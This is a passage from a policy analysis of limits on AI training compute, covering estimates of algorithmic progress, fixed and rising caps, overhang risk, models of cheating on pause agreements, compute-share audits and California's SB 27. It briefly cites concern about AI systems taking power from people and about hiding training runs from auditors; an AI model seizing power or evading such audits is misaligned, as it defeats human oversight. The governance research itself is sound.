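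Ho has since become less confident in the estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he reports that with updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. His model also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which was clearly false. He accepts a critic's argument that this assumption could have biased the result badly in either direction.

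Later estimates are mostly higher, but they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues started with the price of using open models, divided out the gains from cheaper hardware, and got a factor of about three a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. Its main method gives a factor of six a year, according to Ho, who worked on it. Comparing individual models more directly gives factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but the researchers call that method quite unreliable.

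*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate the progress all developers share from each company's own advantage. The same score took 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. For each level of ability, Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median decline across levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. But results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two or three models. One critic objected that newer models may also be better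 tuned to the benchmarks, so the same score may not mean the same ability. Scher's best guess is 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for an ability-preserving cap to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooling four estimates | 2.5 | 5.0 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices of open models | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 3.5 | 3.7 years |
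| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 | 2.0 years |
| Scher, median and weighted average | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 1.1 years |

A cap lowered at the wrong rate would soon be far too high or far too low. If the cap fell threefold a year while algorithms improved tenfold, a legal run after three years would have 37 times more effective compute than intended. If the two rates were swapped, the cap would be 37 times stricter than necessary. An error in a formula written into a treaty would compound every year, so Miotti's yearly review seems better than an automatic schedule, provided the governments can agree.

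Even a correct average would hide large differences between developers. Mertens and colleagues found that among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. A cap that is right for an average developer therefore gives the most efficient ones the equivalent of several years of progress.

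### Catching up and breaking new ground

The right value of a also depends on whom the cap is meant to restrain. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, in which others can reach a known ability with less compute, from frontier progress, in which better algorithms produce abilities no model had before. The estimate of 16 to 60 covers only catch-up progress.

Followers can catch up faster because they learn from existing models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from a larger "teacher" model. It kept 97% of the teacher's ability and took only 3% as much compute to train. Unless the law also counts the teacher's operations, as Aguirre would, the saving looks like an enormous gain in efficiency. But distillation doesn't help anyone go beyond the teacher.

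Even if everyone obeyed the cap, developers could still copy the large models trained before it took effect. They might match those models' abilities with less and less compute, at something like the catch-up rate. Once they had done so, progress would probably slow to the frontier rate, because nobody could legally train a larger model to copy. A government trying to prevent abilities that no model has yet would base its cuts on the frontier rate. One trying to keep today's strongest abilities from spreading would need to use the faster catch-up rate, and its cap would fall low enough to cover ordinary computers within two or three years.

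### Do algorithms improve as fast when training runs stop growing?

All these estimates come from years when the largest training runs were growing quickly. If some methods work better at larger scales, part of the measured progress came from that growth, which a cap would prevent.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. Most of the changes they tried helped by less than a factor of two, and together the changes helped by less than a factor of ten. But the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over the older LSTM design that grew with scale, from a factor of 6 at 10^15 operations to 26 at 3 × 10^16. When the researchers extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together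 accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured logarithmically.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies these results to caps. In the researchers' projection, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, or about 3.5 times a year. For runs held at 10^18 operations, it improved only 155-fold, or 1.9 times a year. At the lower rate, a cap lowered just fast enough to keep AI ability constant would take more than seven years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 operations. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, and researchers may not find another improvement that large. Forethought concludes that a fixed cap would work better than its supporters had assumed.

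This supports keeping a cap fixed, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and that the researchers extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond that. They also didn't test better data or post-training, which may account for much of the recent progress. Ho notes that models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations is consistent with this. A regulator could reasonably start with a fixed cap and plan to lower it if tests showed that models trained within the cap were getting stronger, but it would be unwise to promise that no cuts would be needed.

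### How much compute does a new algorithm need?

A cap might also slow algorithmic progress directly, since researchers need compute to test ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original publication to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

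Many important ideas needed very little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips, which would cost less than $60 at today's prices. FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the Transformer's main calculations, took 6 × 10^20, or under $900. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without full training runs. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of spreading a large model's training across many chips, ran on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

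Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under two kinds of cap. One limits the total operations a researcher or company may use in a given period, such as 10^21 a month. The other limits the speed of the hardware they may own. Limiting total operations to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would have ruled out about half the innovations, and limiting hardware to eight H100s would have had a similar effect. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

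A cap on individual training runs is much looser than either of these, because it doesn't limit the number of experiments. If it started at 10^24 operations and fell threefold a year, it would take almost seven years to drop below the combined total of FlashAttention's experiments and more than nine to drop below the Transformer's. Lowering the cap would therefore do little to slow this kind of research, which is the reason the cap would have to be lowered.

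The study could underestimate or overestimate how much innovation a cap would prevent. It counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scales. If those took ten times as much compute, a cap would rule out more than Barnett calculated. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully or run their hardware for longer, so some of the innovations that Barnett counts as ruled out would have happened anyway. The catalogue also excludes post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Developers tend to cite their own work, and five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

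The number of operations that innovations require is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 operations in 2028, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps around those levels might then slow research noticeably, which would fit the finding that some methods' benefits appear only at large scale.

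### Controlling research instead

Governments could reduce the need to lower a cap by slowing algorithmic research, as MIRI's draft would. If controls cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a cap lowered to hold ability constant would take more than 11 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 operations, instead of four. The cost of a run at the cap would roughly halve each year, instead of falling more than fourfold. If research stopped completely, the cap could stay where it was, and only cheaper chips would allow more people to afford a run at the cap.

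Barnett thinks governments would need some controls of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months, and would aim them at research that makes AI more capable in general. The innovation study helps explain why monitoring chips wouldn't be enough. Nobody can distinguish a $60 experiment from the ordinary use of a university's computers, so governments would also have to monitor researchers. Barnett suggests tracking them and regularly interviewing them about their work. This monitoring would be easier because few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might be noticed.

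That would be a serious intrusion on people who have done nothing wrong, and it might not work. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments would also have to convince one another that they had no secret programmes, which might mean opening classified laboratories to foreign inspectors, and even an honest government might refuse to do that.

Controls would also prevent useful research. A method that trains a model with a third of the operations saves two thirds of the energy, and it may help a hospital that wants a small model for reading scans as much as a company trying to build superintelligence. Regulators could try to allow medical applications and ban general improvements, but many improvements start in one field and spread to others. MIRI's own draft, as Forethought quotes it, describes banning research as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

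Whether research controls are worth their drawbacks depends on how much progress they would prevent. If most gains need larger training runs, a fixed cap already prevents many of them, and Forethought argues that there is less reason to restrict research as well. If data and post-training keep improving models of the same size, research controls could delay cuts to the cap by years. But the controls are designed for human researchers, and Barnett expects them to become far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

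## A proposal to raise the cap by a fixed factor each year

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed letting the largest training run grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 1.58, until 2050. If a dollar buys only 1.4 times as many operations each year, a run at this cap gets more expensive over time, so most people who can't afford to break the cap at the start still can't ten years later. But governments would have to accept larger training runs every year.

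### The schedule

The cap in year Y is

10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) operations

The cap starts at 10^24 operations on 1 January 2022 and grows a hundredfold each decade. The post appeared after GPT-4's release, but its author chose an earlier starting date. If the cap started from whatever was normal during negotiations, anyone who wanted a looser cap would have a reason to delay them.

The target imitates the 2°C limit in the Paris climate agreement, a single number that people can support for different reasons and pursue with different policies. The post therefore doesn't propose a way to enforce it. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who tracks training compute, suggested the target rate, which matches the growth rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. In 2023 the largest runs were growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold.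 The target would spread ten years of that growth over 25. The post argues that society would lose little, because the economy already needs five to ten years to absorb a shock like ChatGPT.

The post estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.8 × 10^25 operations, which the schedule wouldn't permit until March 2029, six years after OpenAI released the model. With Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25, the date moves up to August 2028. Grok-3's training wouldn't be allowed until 2035. One commenter doubted that anyone would agree to the schedule, since every company without its own GPT-4 would be accepting second-class status until 2029. The problem is bigger now, because many more companies have trained models that exceed the schedule's cap.

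DeepSeek-V3 would have been legal when it came out in December 2024, because the cap would have reached almost 4 × 10^24 operations by then. The schedule would have allowed this model about four years before it allowed GPT-4, which is weaker.

The post answers this by proposing to measure an "effective training footprint", which goes up whenever a major new algorithm reduces the operations needed for a given score, but this changes the proposal completely. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2022, a footprint of 10^25 in January 2027 is about 4 × 10^22 actual operations, which cost roughly $57,000. Under this measure, the cap on actual operations falls by almost half each year, with all the enforcement problems of a falling cap. The post's date for GPT-4 and the calculations below use actual operations.

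### What a run at the cap would cost

At these rates, a run at the cap gets about 13% more expensive each year (1.58 / 1.4).

| January | Cap (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the cap | Cost of a run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^25 | $14 million | $14 million |
| 2032 | 10^26 | $26 million | $2.6 million |
| 2037 | 10^27 | $48 million | $480,000 |
| 2047 | 10^29 | $170 million | $17,000 |

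The annual gain of 1.4 is an assumption, close to the doubling every two years that the post takes from Moore's law. At Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49, the cost of a run at the cap would rise only 6% a year. At the top of Epoch's range, 1.66, it would fall by almost 5% a year. During the recent chip shortage, it would have risen from about $7 million at the H100 rents of September 2024 to about $20 million two years later.

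A rising cap only keeps out people who already can't afford a training run at the cap, and a funded start-up or a small government can easily afford $14 million. Excluding them would require a higher starting cap, which would legalise larger models from the first day. Anyone whose budget grows faster than 13% a year will also eventually be able to afford a training run at the cap.

Raising the cap each year benefits large developers more than small ones. Under a fixed cap of 10^26 operations, the follower with $10 million catches up with the leader with $1 billion in just under eight years. If the cap grows 1.58-fold a year, the leader's run starts 14 times larger than the follower's and is 100 times larger after 16 years. At that point the leader is limited by its budget rather than by the cap. The performance effect that a fixed cap suppresses returns, though more slowly than without a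 cap.

### The break-even rate

If the cap rises as fast as price-performance, here by a factor of 1.4 a year, a training run at the cap always costs the same. The number of people who could afford to break the cap then changes only if their budgets do. Governments could raise the registration threshold for clusters at the same rate, so that home computers improving by 40% a year would never cross it. If the threshold stayed at MIRI's 16 H100-equivalents, they would cross it in 12 to 15 years.

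A break-even cap is a spending limit expressed in operations. Raising it by a fixed factor each year makes it easier to plan for, but the factor can be wrong. If a treaty raises the cap by a factor of 1.4 each year, the cost of a training run at the cap nearly halves in a decade if hardware improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, and doubles if it improves by only 1.3.

Governments could instead tie the cap to a price index, but it would then fluctuate with the rental market. When rents on Ornn's platform rose 22% in a month, such a rule would have cut the cap by 18%, perhaps while developers were in the middle of a training run. Governments could reduce these swings by averaging prices over several years, or by using a fixed factor and correcting it every few years. If the factor is off by only a few per cent a year, they have plenty of time to correct it.

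### The overhang argument

The main argument for raising a cap is that keeping it fixed may be dangerous. Hardware keeps improving while developers can't use it for larger training runs. If the cap then ends or somebody breaks it, the next model could be far larger than any before it, and nobody would have had the chance to study the sizes in between. People call this unused capacity an overhang, though the word used to mean something slightly different. *Hardware overhang*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, uses it to mean having enough hardware to run many powerful systems before anyone has written the software for them.

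If spending stays constant, a fixed cap produces an overhang of 1.4^10, or about 29, after ten years. A developer that spent $140 million on a run at the cap in the first year could spend the same amount after repeal on a run 29 times larger. The jump is bigger for a developer that could have afforded more than the cap all along. The table shows what happens if a cap that starts at 10^26 disappears after ten years.

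| Rule | Cap after 10 years (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the cap | Jump with $140 million | Jump with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | $4.8 million | 29-fold | 210-fold |
| Rising 1.4-fold a year | 2.9 × 10^27 | $140 million | None | 7-fold |
| Rising 1.58-fold a year | 10^28 | $480 million | None | 2-fold |

Under the break-even cap, the richer developer's overhang stays at about sevenfold. One commenter on the 2023 post called this a constant overhang and wanted the cap to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, so that the gap would gradually close. Another commenter pointed out that a cap rising by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year already does this.

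Some estimates of the jump are much too high. In the comments on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post from August 2023, one reader got a factor of 32,000 after three years: 64 from hardware, 64 from algorithms and 8 from higher spending. A hardware gain of 64 in three years means that chips get four times better every year. If they improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, the three-year gain is 2.7. Algorithms shouldn't count at all, since legal models would already use the better methods.

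### Would the chips exist?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* itself argues the opposite, that AI capabilities would not quickly return to where they would have been if large runs had never stopped. Its argument is that a stop would reduce demand for chips, research, infrastructure and staff all at once, and that progress in each takes time to restart.

This argument is stronger against a complete pause than against a cap. Several commenters replied that a limit on only the largest runs would let most of the industry continue, and estimates of compute use support them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A cap on the final training run would leave most of the demand for computing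 power in place.

Even if enough chips exist worldwide, a developer may not be able to train on them immediately. The 210-fold jump in the table corresponds to a run of about 2 × 10^28 operations, which would take 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the largest data centres take roughly two to five years to build, and that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. Governments would therefore have warning of the jump if developers had to build the cluster from scratch. But developers could switch a cluster to training much faster if they had already built it to serve customers, which is quite likely under a cap that doesn't restrict inference.

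Inexperience would also limit a sudden jump in the size of training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) points out that a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 the year before, and that an overhang matters only if the cap ends suddenly or somebody evades it. A cap could end through an expiry date, a court ruling or a scare about a foreign rival, so the article advises governments to plan what comes afterwards and suggests a gradually rising ceiling as one option. Governments could also keep a cap fixed for ten years and then raise it in steps, if they still controlled it by then.

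### Looking for precedents

If overhangs are common, other technologies should show them. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for cases in which an outside event halted a technology, its main input kept improving, and progress then caught up. It found no good example in 135 entries from a database of costs and production and 21 case studies of technological progress, several hundred graphs in all.

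The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite return to the old trend. However, few people were trying, and with more money somebody might have built such a car years earlier.

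Americans drank less after the United States government repealed Prohibition than they had before it began. That doesn't suggest a sudden flood of cheap alcohol, although AI Impacts couldn't find usable price data. Bans are also rarely lifted in full. Biologists paused all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the pause a year later. Investors and students may have gone elsewhere in the meantime.

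In the comments on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, as an example. After it lapsed, the tonnage of the US Navy rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The author checked the tonnage data and concluded that they weren't reliable even to within a factor of two. The Second World War would also have caused a building boom with or without a treaty.

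I think the search is weaker evidence than its result suggests. Hardly any of the technologies had both a long ban and a clean repeal, so there were few chances to see an overhang. A commenter at AI Impacts adds that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper during a pause. Even if governments seldom repeal bans, that does not reduce the risk from somebody breaking the cap in secret.

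### Two models of a pause

Later work has focused on secret violations. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving their AI while computing power keeps growing. One country starts six months behind the other. If it cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waits a year, it then needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7 months.

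The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and deterrence requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. The cost reaches that limit after 18.9 months, when the time to respond has shrunk to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months.

These dates depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain, and on computing power doubling every six months, or growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI's measure of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so the real dates may be later. Gan also finds that a follower who passes the frozen leader may still lose the longer race once the leader restarts. But the basic mechanism would apply to a fixed cap too. Under a slowly rising cap, a cheat would have to catch up with rivals that are still advancing,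 and in Gan's model a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether the rapid progress after a pause cancels out its benefit. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause near the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75%. The developer has more compute when it resumes, so it spends less time in each dangerous stage. This result assumes that going through a stage twice as fast makes each month at most twice as dangerous. If danger rises faster than that because people can't keep up, the rapid progress could make the pause harmful. Nobody has measured how danger changes with speed, and the case for raising a cap to avoid an overhang depends largely on that relationship.

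The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) warns that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff once an international agreement dissolves. The group's own plan for such an agreement therefore includes a remedy other than a rising cap, "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the new computing power would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. This would deal with the overhang without legalising larger models, but governments would have to give a rival the means to destroy hardware in their data centres.

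### How much delay a rising cap gives up

A rising cap keeps the number of potential lawbreakers down partly by making larger runs legal. It doesn't make any given ability more expensive.

Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and a model becomes dangerous at 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest legal run. With no cap, and training runs growing fivefold a year, developers reach that level in about two and a half years. They take 4.4 years under a cap that rises 1.58-fold a year, 4.8 under a break-even cap, and 6.3 under a fixed cap. The rising cap in the 2023 proposal therefore gives up about half of the delay that a fixed cap provides. That is a large sacrifice if the purpose is to keep anyone from building such a model, but a more reasonable one if the purpose is to give society time to adapt.

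The break-even rate is enough for enforcement alone. The additional growth in the 0.2 target mostly reduces the overhang of the richest developers, but it shortens the delay by almost five months in this example.

The growth rate would also have to respond to what people learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who doesn't know what a company has privately learned about a technology's dangers and can't undo the technology's spread. In the model, limiting how far the company may scale up in each period gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. But the regulator resets that limit as evidence comes in, and bad news can stop growth entirely. A schedule that fixes growth at 58% a year until 2050 doesn't allow for such changes.

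## Limits set by share of compute or by measured ability

Several proposals from 2026 would limit AI development without capping training at a fixed number of operations. A California bill and a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist wants the leading developers to agree on a limit to how well a model can predict text, combined with other measurements. A share limit applies to a few large companies, so cheaper chips don't increase the number of companies a regulator has to watch, but they do let those companies do more research each year. A limit on ability stays the same however cheap training becomes, but inspectors can't check it by counting chips.

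### Reserving compute for customers and safety

In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project published four options for doing so within the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.

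The second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including training better models. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that used it to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

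The third option limits the models a company may use to automate AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Under the fourth, outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government could require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below, say, 1% per month, which would allow about 11% over a year. The group considers this the best system if governments can run it well, but warns that it depends on subjective judgements that an incompetent or malicious government could get wrong.

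In November, two of the group's members replaced the two minimum shares with a single ceiling on capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a company might divide its compute before and after such a change.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training that improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
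| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the ceiling, so the company goes from 66% to 20%. The definition of capabilities work is broad, covering experiments on algorithms, the preparation of training data, the training itself, and any AI systems the company runs to help with these. A safety project also counts if it makes models more capable.

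A share limit covers the experiments that a cap on training runs leaves out. It also limits AI systems that do research, because running them takes compute. Barnett expected controls on human researchers to become much less effective once AI could do their work. A share limit is one way to keep some control after that happens.

### Disclosures and audits

To show how it divides its compute, a company would log every job on its chips. Each entry would record who started the job, including any AI agent, the type of chip, the hours used, and details such as the model or data involved. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and people would then share the task of sorting the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.

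The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen (2026) say on the proposal's website that each disclosure should explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It should also describe about 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random, with probability proportional to the compute they used. Larger projects are therefore more likely to be chosen, which makes it risky to hide a major training run under a harmless label.

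An outside auditor would verify all this. Dean and Larsen want the company to publish its figures in documents that carry penalties for false reporting, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires and moving later to financial disclosures. Executives could still lie, or staff could mislead them, but the penalties would give a chief executive a strong reason to have the figures checked internally before signing them.

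Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure could withstand a determined effort to cheat. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for research might be using 21%, so even the improved audit would leave a large uncertainty about how much research it was doing.

These audits would require far more access than checks on a training cap, where an inspector needs to know little beyond the size of each run. That much access may be acceptable for five companies with large legal departments, but the audits would be unworkable for thousands of small ones.

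### The estimated delay

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% ceiling from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. The term refers to a period when AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress becomes far faster than it is today. They call the estimate rough and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan. They also think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI systems from taking power from people, so governments should use the time to prepare something more durable, such as MIRI's international agreement.

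A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Going from 66% to 15% cuts the compute for capabilities research by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the combined computing power of newly sold AI chips does, its compute for capabilities research would stay about 19 months behind where it would otherwise have been (ln 4.4 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.6 years).

The real delay could be shorter, because researchers with less compute would choose their experiments more carefully, and Barnett's study of 36 innovations found that many important ideas needed very little compute. It could also be longer, because the loss accumulates when a late discovery holds up the work that builds on it. The delay also depends on how fast the company's compute is growing. If it grew only 1.4-fold a year, the company would need over four years to make up for the cut.

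The estimate matters less if companies elsewhere keep going at full speed, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was already within six to seven months of the best closed models on hacking tests. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. This is plausible while Chinese companies are copying, but it would not apply to a company that has caught up and can make progress by itself.

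### SB 27

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a share limit in California's legislature as SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring it and AB 1.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would limit the share of compute that companies devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much compute goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

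Press accounts of the bill don't give the percentage, and they differ on what it would apply to. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes a limit on compute used to build more capable systems, which is broader than a limit on self-improvement. If the limit covers only self-improvement, a company might avoid it by keeping people in charge of a project. The two definitions will overlap more as AI systems take over more of the research, but companies would have good reason to argue about the boundary.

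The accounts also leave some doubt about when the limits would start. Data Governance Signal reports that the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before setting any limits. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes the trigger as a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control over their systems. The office could then limit research, require a minimum share of compute for reducing risks, or delay a company's internal use of new models. Mowshowitz, who read the bill, adds that it could lead to limits on how fast, and even how far, capabilities advance.

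Quarterly reviews would make this limit much more flexible than the European threshold or the one in SB 53. That flexibility could also make it easier for companies to get the limit raised; American officials once raised an export limit after a letter from industry. The required findings should help, because the office would have to explain publicly why it was raising or lowering the limit.

Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among the supporters of SB 27. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, likes other parts of the bill but worries about using a fraction of compute as a measure. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

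### Growth under a fixed share

A share limit doesn't stop research from growing. Suppose a company has computing power equal to a million H100s, and its hardware budget stays the same but buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year. If research is limited to 15% of the company's computing power, it also grows 1.4-fold a year.

| Years from now | H100-equivalents for capabilities research | Largest possible run in one year (FLOP) | Share that would keep research at today's level |
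|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 15% |
| 5 | 810,000 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 4.3 million | 5.5 × 10^28 | 0.5% |

The third column assumes that the company puts its whole research share into one run at 40% utilisation. That run would exceed Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations even in the first year, so a government worried about one very large model can't rely on a share limit alone.

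The office could keep the amount of research constant by cutting the share each quarter. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year, each cut would be about 8%, and the first would lower the limit from 15% to 13.8%. With 2.5-fold growth, each cut would be about 20%, and the limit would fall to 6% after a year. To hold back ability as well, the office would have to cut the share further as algorithms improved.

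Lowering a limit on share of compute avoids the main problem with lowering a training cap, which is that students and hobbyists become potential lawbreakers. Anyone with a single good chip can exceed a cap that has been cut from 10^24 to 10^22 operations. If the regulator cuts a share limit from 15% to 3% to keep up with better chips and algorithms, the same companies have to comply, and inspectors visit the same offices.

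The jump after a repeal would also be smaller. A company held at 15% could return to 66% and immediately do 4.4 times as much research, whether the limit had lasted one year or ten. After ten years of a fixed training cap, the jump could be 29-fold or more.

But a percentage limit favours the largest companies. Under a 15% limit, a company with a million H100-equivalents can use 150,000 for research, while one with 200,000 can use only 30,000. The smaller company can't catch up by concentrating on research, as start-ups often do, because for each additional research chip it needs between six and seven chips in total. It has to find customers for the rest, which isn't much of a burden if those customers cover the cost. A company like Google, with large existing services, may find this easiest, depending on which of its chips count under the law.

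### A company outside the list

According to Focal News, Becker said SB 27 would apply to the five companies moving fastest but didn't name them. If the law does cover a fixed number of companies, the sixth has no limit even when it is nearly as advanced as the fifth.

An unrestricted company can do the same research with much less hardware. A listed company with a million H100-equivalents has 150,000 for research, and a company that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities can match that with about 227,000 in total. At the 2025 price of $26,000 per H100, those 227,000 cost $5.9 billion. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, the price falls to $1.1 billion in five years and about $200 million in ten.

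By then the listed companies will have grown too, so the outsider won't necessarily have caught up with them. If the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, a share limit may be good enough. If a certain amount of research is dangerous whoever does it, cheaper hardware brings more companies within reach of it every year, as it does with training runs. A share limit keeps the number of companies the law covers small even as the number that could become dangerous grows.

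Data Governance Signal says the reporting duty is for "large frontier AI developers", which sounds more like a category than a list. If SB 27 uses a category, new companies would enter it automatically as they grew. SB 53 already defines large developers by revenue, and AB 1 would define them by research spending. Both definitions start from a number of operations. The old thresholds are useful here because a company that has to notify the state when it trains a model above 10^25 operations can't easily grow to the size of the leaders unnoticed. The state could then decide whether to give it a share limit.

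### Pachocki's limit on prediction

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that the leading developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross these limits until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next. If the text has N tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th one, then

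log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) / N

Log-perplexity is the same kind of loss that Gundlach and colleagues use, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 gives a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.7, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

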